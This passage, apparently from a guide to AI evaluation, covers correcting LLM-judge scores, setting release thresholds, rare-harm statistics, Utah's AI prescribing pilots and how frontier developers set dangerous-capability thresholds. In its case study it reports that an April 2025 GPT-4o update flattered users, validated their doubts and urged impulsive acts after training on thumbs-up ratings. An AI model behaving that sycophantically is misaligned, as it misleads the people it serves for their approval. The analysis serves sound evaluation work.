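The other two positions are compatible, since both depend on the squared correlation between judge and human. Kim's example assumes a judge that explains 70% of the variance, while Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the system can't explain more than half. The measured gains are closer to the pessimistic view, with a factor of about 1.6 for Amazon's search labels and 1.55 for PP-Rank's simulated votes. The earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found a factor above 1.5, and none reached 2.

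A factor of 1.4 can still be useful. For the retailer, it is equivalent to 89 extra ratings. If each rating took an expert an hour, as the comparisons in GDPval did, using the judge would save more than two weeks of work. If ratings cost a few cents each, buying more of them may be simpler.

The best default is therefore to use the judge as an aid and to estimate the savings cautiously. For a system that may be better than the judge, an evaluator should budget for at least half the human ratings the study would need without the judge. The evaluator should plan on fewer only if judging is clearly easier than the task and a pilot confirms it.

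## Choosing a release threshold and testing whether a system meets it

The retailer combined 2,000 judge scores with 200 staff ratings to get a corrected estimate that 73.4% of its assistant's replies are good. Whether that is good enough for customers depends on the release threshold, which is the result a system must reach, or stay below, for a given release decision. In ordinary product development, a company can base the threshold on the consequences of errors, on a baseline such as human staff or the previous version, or on the rate of harm it will tolerate.

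### Pricing good and bad replies

Suppose a good reply saves the retailer three minutes of staff time. A bad one costs seven, because someone has to find the mistake, correct it and apologise. If a share *p* of replies is good, the assistant saves on average

3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 7

minutes per reply. The saving is positive only if *p* is above 7/10, so the floor is 0.70. For any gain *G* from a good reply and loss *L* from a bad one, the same steps give

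floor = *L* / (*L* + *G*).

At 73.4%, the assistant saves 0.34 minutes per reply, or about 57 hours of work per 10,000 replies. The judge's uncorrected figure of 82% implies a saving of 1.2 minutes per reply, three and a half times as much.

The floor depends only on the ratio of the two amounts of time, which helps because nobody knows them exactly. If a bad reply wastes six minutes, the floor is 0.67, and if it wastes nine, the floor is 0.75. A retailer that also counts five minutes of the customer's time for each bad reply has a total loss of 12 minutes and a floor of 0.80. Deciding whose time to count is a value judgment that testing can't settle.

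Having staff read every draft before it goes out lowers the floor to 1/3. Reading takes a minute, so a good draft saves two minutes and a bad one wastes one, as long as the reader notices that it is bad. An assistant can therefore be worth using with human review long before it is reliable enough to use without it.

### Matching people or the previous version

When the assistant would replace an older version or people, the retailer can use their performance as the threshold. Covidence, which makes software for systematic reviews of research, starts from the precision and recall of two reviewers who work independently and then agree on an answer. A model that matches the pair reaches only the "Medium" level on Covidence's scale, and features with more automation need stronger results. The company's reason is that people make varied mistakes, many of which a second reviewer catches, while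 a model can repeat one misunderstanding across many records. But once someone notices a repeated error, a single fix may remove it everywhere.

Evaluators should measure the human baseline instead of assuming it. In METR's study of code patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so those patches would also have missed a 90% threshold.

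Most companies don't need a new version to be at least as good as the baseline in every respect. They can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss against the baseline that they decide in advance doesn't matter. For the retailer, a drop of five percentage points wastes half a minute per reply (10 minutes × 0.05), so a five-point margin makes sense only if the new version brings a benefit worth more than that time, such as lower running costs.

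The new version passes only if its loss is smaller than the margin, even allowing for chance. Suppose staff rate 200 replies from each version and find 74% good for the new one and 76% for the old. The difference is −2 points with a standard error of 4.3, so the loss could plausibly be as large as 2 + 1.645 × 4.3 = 9 points. The new version fails, although the difference is far from statistically significant. A rule of "no significant drop" would have allowed the release, and that rule is easier to satisfy when fewer replies are rated. If the versions were truly equal, the retailer would need about 950 ratings of each for an 80% chance of passing, or fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

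Margins can also add up. If each version is allowed to be five points worse than the one before, the score can fall by 20 points over four releases. Comparing each new version with the same fixed baseline prevents this.

### Testing the assistant against 0.70

The retailer's estimate of 0.734 is above the floor of 0.70, but it could be above it by luck. A one-sided 95% lower bound allows for this:

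lower bound = estimate − 1.645 × standard error.

If the retailer releases only when the bound is above 0.70, an assistant whose true share is 0.70 or less has at most a 5% chance of being released.

| Evidence | Estimate | Standard error | Lower bound | Above 0.70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 judge scores, uncorrected | 0.82 | 0.009 | 0.81 | Yes |
| 200 human ratings alone | 0.74 | 0.031 | 0.69 | No |
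| Both combined, with the judge's errors corrected | 0.734 | 0.026 | 0.69 | No |

The assistant passes on the uncorrected judge scores only because the judge overrates its replies. It fails after correction, but this doesn't show that it is below the floor, only that there is too little evidence to rule that out. With about 325 human ratings and the same 2,000 judge scores, the lower bound would reach 0.70 if the estimates stayed the same. But the estimates will change as new ratings come in, and even if the true share is exactly 73.4%, the assistant would have only about a 50% chance of passing with 325 ratings. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 790 human ratings.

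Requiring a lower bound puts the burden of proof on the new system, which makes sense when a mistaken release is harder to correct than a delay. A retailer that cared only about average time saved could reasonably object, because its best estimate is that releasing the assistant saves time, so each week of further testing probably wastes some. If the retailer can switch the assistant off within the hour, it might release it to a small share of customers and collect the missing ratings there.

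### Rare harms and the rule of three

Some failures are too rare to show up in an average and too serious to ignore. For these, a company can decide the highest rate it will tolerate and test whether the true rate is lower. (Thresholds for catastrophic misuse need a different approach, because nobody can wait to count the failures.)

If a system fails at a rate *r*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

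*r* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 trials supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about 1%. A rate below one in 500 takes 1,500 clean trials, and one in 10,000 takes 30,000. If a single failure turns up, the 3 becomes 4.7, and the evaluator needs about 475 trials to support the same 1%.

The retailer's 200 staff-rated replies are therefore almost no use for finding privacy leaks. If an assistant gives a customer's address to a stranger in one reply out of 500, there is a 67% chance that a sample of 200 replies will contain no such leak.

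Automated checks can cover far more replies than people can read, but the leaks they miss weaken the evidence. If a program catches only half of all leaks, 300 clean results support a leak rate below 2%, not 1%. The retailer can plant leaks in test replies to measure how many the program misses. The trials also have to resemble the use in question. Three hundred clean replies to honest customers are no evidence of how the assistant will respond to someone trying to trick it, and the failure rate on trick questions isn't the rate honest customers will encounter.

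### Which results can stop a release

A blocking measure stops the release if the system fails it, however good the other results are. A bad result on a monitored measure leads to an investigation but doesn't stop the release by itself. The retailer might block on the share of good replies, on privacy leaks and on false promises about money, and monitor warmth and length.

Measures can conflict. For example, stricter identity checks reduce leaks but leave more customers without an answer. In AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* recommends identifying such conflicts, considering a limit for each competing measure, and recording the final thresholds and the reasons for them.

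Every additional blocking measure also makes it harder for a good system to pass. If a system is good enough to pass five measures and has an 80% chance of passing each, it will pass all five only about a third of the time, assuming the results are independent. Adding measures doesn't make mistaken releases more likely, because a system that falls short on any one measure still has at most a 5% chance of passing it. Teams with little data should therefore use few blocking measures.

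Good average performance shouldn't offset a severe failure. The retailer's cost rule counts every bad reply as seven minutes lost, however serious it is. Suppose one reply in 500 leaks an address and the rest are perfect. The good replies save about 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, per leak. If dealing with a leak takes longer than that, as it easily could if lawyers are involved, the assistant does more harm than good despite a quality score of 99.8%. The customers who save time also aren't the ones whose addresses leak. NIST's ARIA pilot avoided this offsetting by using the worst of its three test results as the application's score.

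Averages hide weak results for small groups in the same way. Say 90% of customers write in English and get good replies 77% of the time, while 10% write in Spanish and get them 45% of the time. The overall share is 73.8%, which is above the floor, but each Spanish reply loses 2.5 minutes on average. The retailer would save more time by releasing the assistant only in English. A separate floor for each group would reveal this, but only with enough ratings. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 Spanish replies, so the standard error of their share of good replies would be 11 points. To give a group with 77% good replies an 80% chance of clearing 0.70, the retailer would need about 220 human ratings from that group.

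Covidence similarly argues that the lower end of a model's performance across kinds of work determines whether it is safe to use, because a model with high average precision may do badly on complicated studies that matter most to a review's conclusions. This lower end differs from the statistical lower bound because collecting more ratings narrows the uncertainty about an average but does not improve the model's performance on difficult studies.

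### The same models, another statistic

Even with a fixed threshold and plenty of data, which systems pass can depend on the choice of statistic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

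The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers' main measure is much stricter. It is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

A small fault can greatly lower the score on the stricter measure. Suppose a model gets three of the four questions in a family right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. Its single-try score is 23/24, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only five of them leave out the wrong answer, so the model's consistency score for the family is 33%.

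A release bar of 95% on single tries would pass six of the 18 models. A bar of 90% on consistency would pass only GPT-6.2 Astra, at 92.4%. Its 95% interval extends down to about 88%, so no model would pass if the lower bound had to meet the bar. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on single tries (96.1% to 95.6%) but lower on consistency (79.1% to 80.5%). Of these two, only GPT-6.1 Sol would pass a 96% bar on single tries, and only Gemini 4 Carbon would pass an 80% bar on consistency, although both gaps are well within the margin of error.

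Using human accuracy as the threshold would give yet another result. People answered the original question from each family correctly 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the models did better than that on single tries across all the variants. If anything, this baseline overstates human accuracy, because the researchers kept only families whose original question at least three of four people had solved. Nobody measured whether the same person would get all 16 answers right.

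The single-try rate is the right statistic for the retailer's cost rule because each reply saves or wastes time once. Consistency matters more when a task fails if any one of its steps fails, or when customers compare the answers they got. The cause of a model's errors also matters, because a company could learn to send staff the questions that the model gets wrong every time, but couldn't predict errors on questions where its answers vary between attempts. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the shortfall to each.

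Consistency also depended heavily on the type of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but 69.9% on vision. Its overall score of 80.5% hides this gap, which matters to anyone building a product that reads photographs. These percentages don't predict consistency in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

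### Fixing the rule and limiting the retests

The retailer's result is so close to the floor that small choices decide whether it passes. The corrected estimate fails with a 95% lower bound but just passes with a 90% one, at 0.701. It also passes if the estimated time lost to a bad reply is six minutes instead of seven. Either choice is defensible, and a team that has spent months on the assistant will find the option that passes more persuasive after seeing the results.

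The retailer can fix this by writing the rule down first. The rule should specify the measure, how to sample the replies, which replies to exclude, the threshold, the confidence level, and who decides if the results conflict. The retailer can still change the rule later for a good reason, but everyone will be able to see the change.

Retesting a system until it passes makes the test easier to pass, just as lowering the threshold would. Suppose the retailer tests at 200 ratings, fails, collects 125 more and tests again. For an assistant exactly at the floor, the chance of passing at least one of the two tests is about 7.6%, up from 5% for a single test. Planning for both tests and allowing a 2.5% chance of error at each keeps the total at or below 5%, but with the same estimates the assistant would then need about 470 ratings to pass instead of 325.

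Testing many versions increases the risk of a false pass even more. If ten versions are exactly at the floor and each is tested on its own sample, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Dividing the 5% by ten brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the estimate a version needs to pass from about 0.74 to 0.77. It's usually cheaper to choose the best version with the automated judge, then test only that version, once, on new replies that staff have rated for the test.

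### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence that the company had before the launch:

- Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used for deployment tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.
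- In a trial that gave the new version to a small number of users, they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI went ahead with the release because of positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

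The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. As part of the update, OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users. The company's user trials measure these ratings, among other things, so the trial partly tested whether the training had worked. Ratings given right after a reply are also a poor way to detect flattery, because people tend to enjoy it.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the expert testers' "vibe checks". The testers were right this time, but one case isn't enough to tell how much weight their unease deserves. If they feel that something is off about half of all updates and most of those turn out fine, blocking them all would mostly hold back good updates. OpenAI could find out by recording the testers' verdicts on each update and comparing them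 with what happened after launch.

A less demanding rule would be to pause the release when testers object, turn the objection into a specific test and run it. A few hundred conversations in which users state a mistaken belief or a rash plan, with people rating the replies, might well have exposed the problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception and personality problems, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. Before the update, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The promise doesn't specify how strong a tester's objection has to be, so the decision will still depend on who makes it.

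### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tied its threshold to the amount of human review. In a pilot that Nolla Health announced in October 2026, the company's AI prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The company describes three stages in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system refers to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the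 third.

Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company's safety protocol part of a contract, which the parties can change only in a document they all sign. This is a stronger commitment than an internal release plan. To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and must get the state's written approval. Under the agreement, the state grants relief from its rules but does not endorse the product.

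The rule of three gives the strongest claim that a record with no failures could support. The table includes Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the pilot.

| Pilot and stage | Patients | Physician review | Rate of serious harm that a clean record supports |
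|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first | 100 | Before issue | Below 3% |
| Nolla, second | 500 | After issue | Below 0.6% |
| Doctronic, first | 250 | Before issue | Below 1.2% |
| Doctronic, second | 1,000 | After issue | Below 0.3% |

Even the 3% bound applies only to the AI and the physicians together, because the physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient. The second stage is the first to test the AI alone. If its 500 patients include the original 100, only 400 will have used the AI unsupervised, and the bound rises from 0.6% to 0.75%. A rate just under 0.6% would still mean almost 300 serious events among 50,000 patients. Harm from acne creams is probably far rarer than that, but the main evidence for this is decades of experience with the drugs, which the company itself cites. Doctronic's longer stages make sense because it renews medicines for chronic conditions,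 where a mistake could do more damage.

Meeting the 95% agreement target on only 100 prescriptions is also weak evidence that the true rate is that high. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the lower bound on the true rate is about 90%. To support a true rate above 95%, they would have to agree with at least 99. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, but a system with a true rate of 96% would reach 99 out of 100 only about 9% of the time. Requiring 99 agreements would therefore reject most systems that meet the target, while a more lenient test would pass some that don't. Keeping physicians involved after the first stage is a sensible way to address this.

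Agreement may also be too high because physicians who see the AI's recommendation first accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves, as translators did when they left planted errors in place. To measure how often this happens, one of the two physicians in the first stage could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

By the third stage, the pilot depends heavily on what patients report. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were unsuitable, a random review of 100 would include at least one unsuitable prescription about 65% of the time. Patients who develop a rash will probably tell someone, and a physician will then look at the case, but patients whose cream doesn't work may just stop using it without telling anyone.

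## How AI developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities

The retailer's assistant has to score above 0.70 before customers can use it. When a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a high score counts against release, at least until the developer adds safeguards. The developer also has to allow for the model being more capable than it looked in the test, whereas someone testing quality has to allow for the system being worse than it looked.

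METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies that twelve AI developers have published. The policies all use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards.

### From a written threat to a decision

Developers usually work through four steps:

1. They describe a threat in words, including who would misuse the model and how much it would have to help.
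2. They run cheap automated tests. A model that can't answer basic questions about a task is unlikely to help anyone do it, so a low score can rule the capability out.
3. If the score is too high for that, experts probe the model, and the developer may run an uplift trial to see how much better people do with it than without it.
4. Named executives decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or whether they can't rule it out, and what follows.

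Automated tests are good at ruling out dangerous capabilities but poor at confirming them. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, contains questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. That score doesn't show that a novice with o3 could do a virologist's work, which also takes equipment, practice and manual skill. But developers can no longer use the test to rule out dangerous capabilities in o3 or stronger models.

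Other tests also become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The practical ceiling is about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Once every new model scores near the ceiling, people can't tell from the score whether a model is slightly or vastly more capable than the last one, and they have to make the decision on other evidence. Writing harder tests restores the automated step only until models master those too. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role safety policies assign them.

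### Three frameworks

The table compares the versions in force in late 2026: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold in biology | Significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | "High": meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | "Critical Capability Level": enough help for actors with limited resources to add severe harm |
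| Automated evidence | Capability tests, which the policy does not fix in advance | "Scalable evaluations" with preset warning scores | "Early-warning evaluations" with alert scores |
| Human evidence | Expert testing, staff judgement and outside review | "Deep dives", such as expert probing and trials | A wider assessment of capabilities and risks |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
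| What follows | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security for the model's weights | Safeguards before release | A written safety case and tighter security before broad release |

An early version of Anthropic's policy required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a threshold, in case tests underestimated the model's capabilities. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It now judges the margin for error case by case.

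Crossing a threshold also no longer commits Anthropic to stop. Under the original policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has promised a delay only when it is clearly ahead of everyone else or when all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is plausible, but any developer could use it, and a policy that depends on competitors is harder for outsiders to check.

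OpenAI's framework sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "High" means that a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" means that it could open new ones. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on legal requirements and said that the framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

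Decisions under this framework can be quick. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, describes tests over the previous few days that found large advances in a coming model, Astra. Based on those results and expert assessments, the company concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. This is deliberately a weaker finding than concluding that Astra had the capability, because a developer that waited for proof would add safeguards after they were needed.

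Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind (2025) had already added to its assessments an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that no model can go into broad use until the governance body has approved its safety case.

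### Biology: expert probing and uplift trials

In expert probing, specialists question a model at length about the difficult parts of a task and judge whether its answers would help. They can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed test can't do. But an expert may skip over an explanation that a novice would need, or overlook an error that would stop a novice, because the expert would correct it without thinking. An uplift trial measures the model's effect on novices directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a design in which novices carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with a model and some without, and the difference in success rates is the uplift.

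Anthropic's current protections for biology date from such a trial. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes giving people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet. Two other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders marked the plans against a rubric, with these average scores:

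| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% (±13) | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% (±11) | 1.7 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% (±13) | 2.5 |

Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with stronger protections as a precaution. It released Sonnet 4 without these protections.

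The figures left a lot of room for that judgement. Within the stated ranges, the multiple for Opus 4 could be anywhere from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12). The control group's score also limits how high the multiple can go. Perfect plans would give a fourfold uplift over a control score of 25%, but a tenfold uplift over a score of 10%. One serious mistake may be enough to ruin a plan, so a plan that earns 63% of the marks doesn't have a 63% chance of working.

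Laboratory trials test people on physical tasks instead of written plans. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work on harmless laboratory tasks with or without language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). On single tasks, the group with models usually did better. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

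Reporting "no significant uplift" would be accurate but not very reassuring, because when so few people succeed in either group, a trial has little chance of detecting even a large effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group. A developer that wants to allow for underestimation should plan for the upper end of the interval, where the models more than double the chance of success on a task.

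Even in a larger trial, volunteers who stop when the trial ends may be less persistent than a real attacker, and many will be worse at getting useful answers out of a model. The harmless tasks may also leave out the hardest step. These problems mostly make uplift look too small, though it could look too large if novices find a simplified exercise easier than the real task.

It is also difficult to choose a comparison group. OpenAI measures a model's help relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A control group recruited today uses today's internet, where AI-written explanations are common. If everyone's starting point rises, a study can measure less uplift even when the absolute danger has grown.

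Trials are also slow. Active Site's results came out in early 2026, after developers had released stronger models than the ones it tested. A developer can keep stronger protections in place while it waits for results, but it can't honestly use an old trial to clear a new model.

An ordinary uplift trial is nearly impossible for Anthropic's higher threshold in biology, which the company revised in May 2026. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it to develop a novel weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of the small number of world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The policy suggests that there are hundreds of such specialists. Nobody could run the real task as an experiment, and few people are qualified to judge a substitute task, so the decision has to depend heavily on expert opinion.

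### AI research: when has progress doubled?

Developers also watch for models that speed up AI research itself, because this could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

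Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would produce a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

The automated evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method, which in its simplest form is the Bradley-Terry model with a benchmark in place of the opponent. The log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's ability, θ, minus the benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but the estimates are fragile when the tests are saturated. A rise from 50% to 51% on a benchmark implies a gain in θ of 0.04, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies a gain of 0.70, about 18 times as much. Near the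 ceiling, a few flawed questions can therefore look like a change in the pace of progress.

METR spent months examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The threshold of 2 falls well inside that interval, so the index alone isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

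Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. Including the unreleased models makes the acceleration much clearer. He also notes that the company's own estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 times in the Haiku system card and about 1.9 times with the newest internal models.

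Human evidence points the same way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three stages:

- Growth in computing power has not doubled, so algorithms have to make up the difference. In the policy's example, a gain of 81 with computing still growing threefold requires algorithms to improve by 27 instead of 3, which is three years' progress in one. Cotra's range is two to three times the normal rate.
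- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour.
- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining the pace takes more still, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own uplift at about 12 times. This is close to the estimate of ten, but Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain, and people are bad at measuring their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. The tools are far better now, so the direction of the error may have changed, but self-reports remain weak evidence for a figure like 12. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, a safety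 research group, suggested that outsiders draft questions for developers to ask their staff.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its share offering that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

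The word "expects" in the threshold allows this and provides the margin for underestimation that a fixed buffer once did. If Anthropic had waited to observe a doubling over several generations of models, it would have recognised the acceleration only long after it began. Cotra thought the threshold already looked crossed before the company said so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold by then.

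Anthropic had also changed the definition that July. Under the new wording, the threshold isn't met if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it is much faster than it would be without AI. The company's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to mark the start of self-reinforcing AI progress. The distinction is sensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach, four months before Anthropic declared it met. That is a reason to have someone outside the company approve such changes.

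Meeting the threshold requires the company to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, systematically test the models' behaviour, and publish reports with outside review. It doesn't by itself stop the company from training or releasing models.

### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

Measurement is getting harder while more decisions depend on it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate time horizons for METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks.

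Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. At the growth rate METR measured, models' time horizons would grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so a report can be badly out of date by the time the next one appears. A new release can trigger an extra analysis, but only if Anthropic judges the model significantly more capable.

Longer horizons also require more human work, because someone has to do each task to measure how long it takes a person. A 27-hour task takes more than three working days. At the current rate, that figure would double twice in about seven months, to 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks. Evaluators need many tasks and several people for each. Models are also improving at work that is hard to score automatically, and for that work people have to grade the output as well as do the tasks for comparison.

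### The dispute over a single yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a much simpler measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should track how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a very large body of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. If a model gives the correct next token, or word fragment, a probability *pᵢ* at each of *N* positions, then

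loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *pᵢ*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, where that probability would be about 50%.

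Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Existing frameworks name a threat and then test for it, but Pachocki wants a limit even though he says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

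The proposal's main attraction is that a limit on general ability, as measured by loss, could catch dangers that nobody has written a test for. Loss also levels off more slowly than exam scores, and measuring it requires no human raters. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, and loss reflects at least some of those gains, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to basing a limit on it. Kaplan argued that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage developers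 to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

The best evidence for the first objection comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The whole difference arose after pretraining. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have permitted nearly all the progress of those years, including models that reason step by step.

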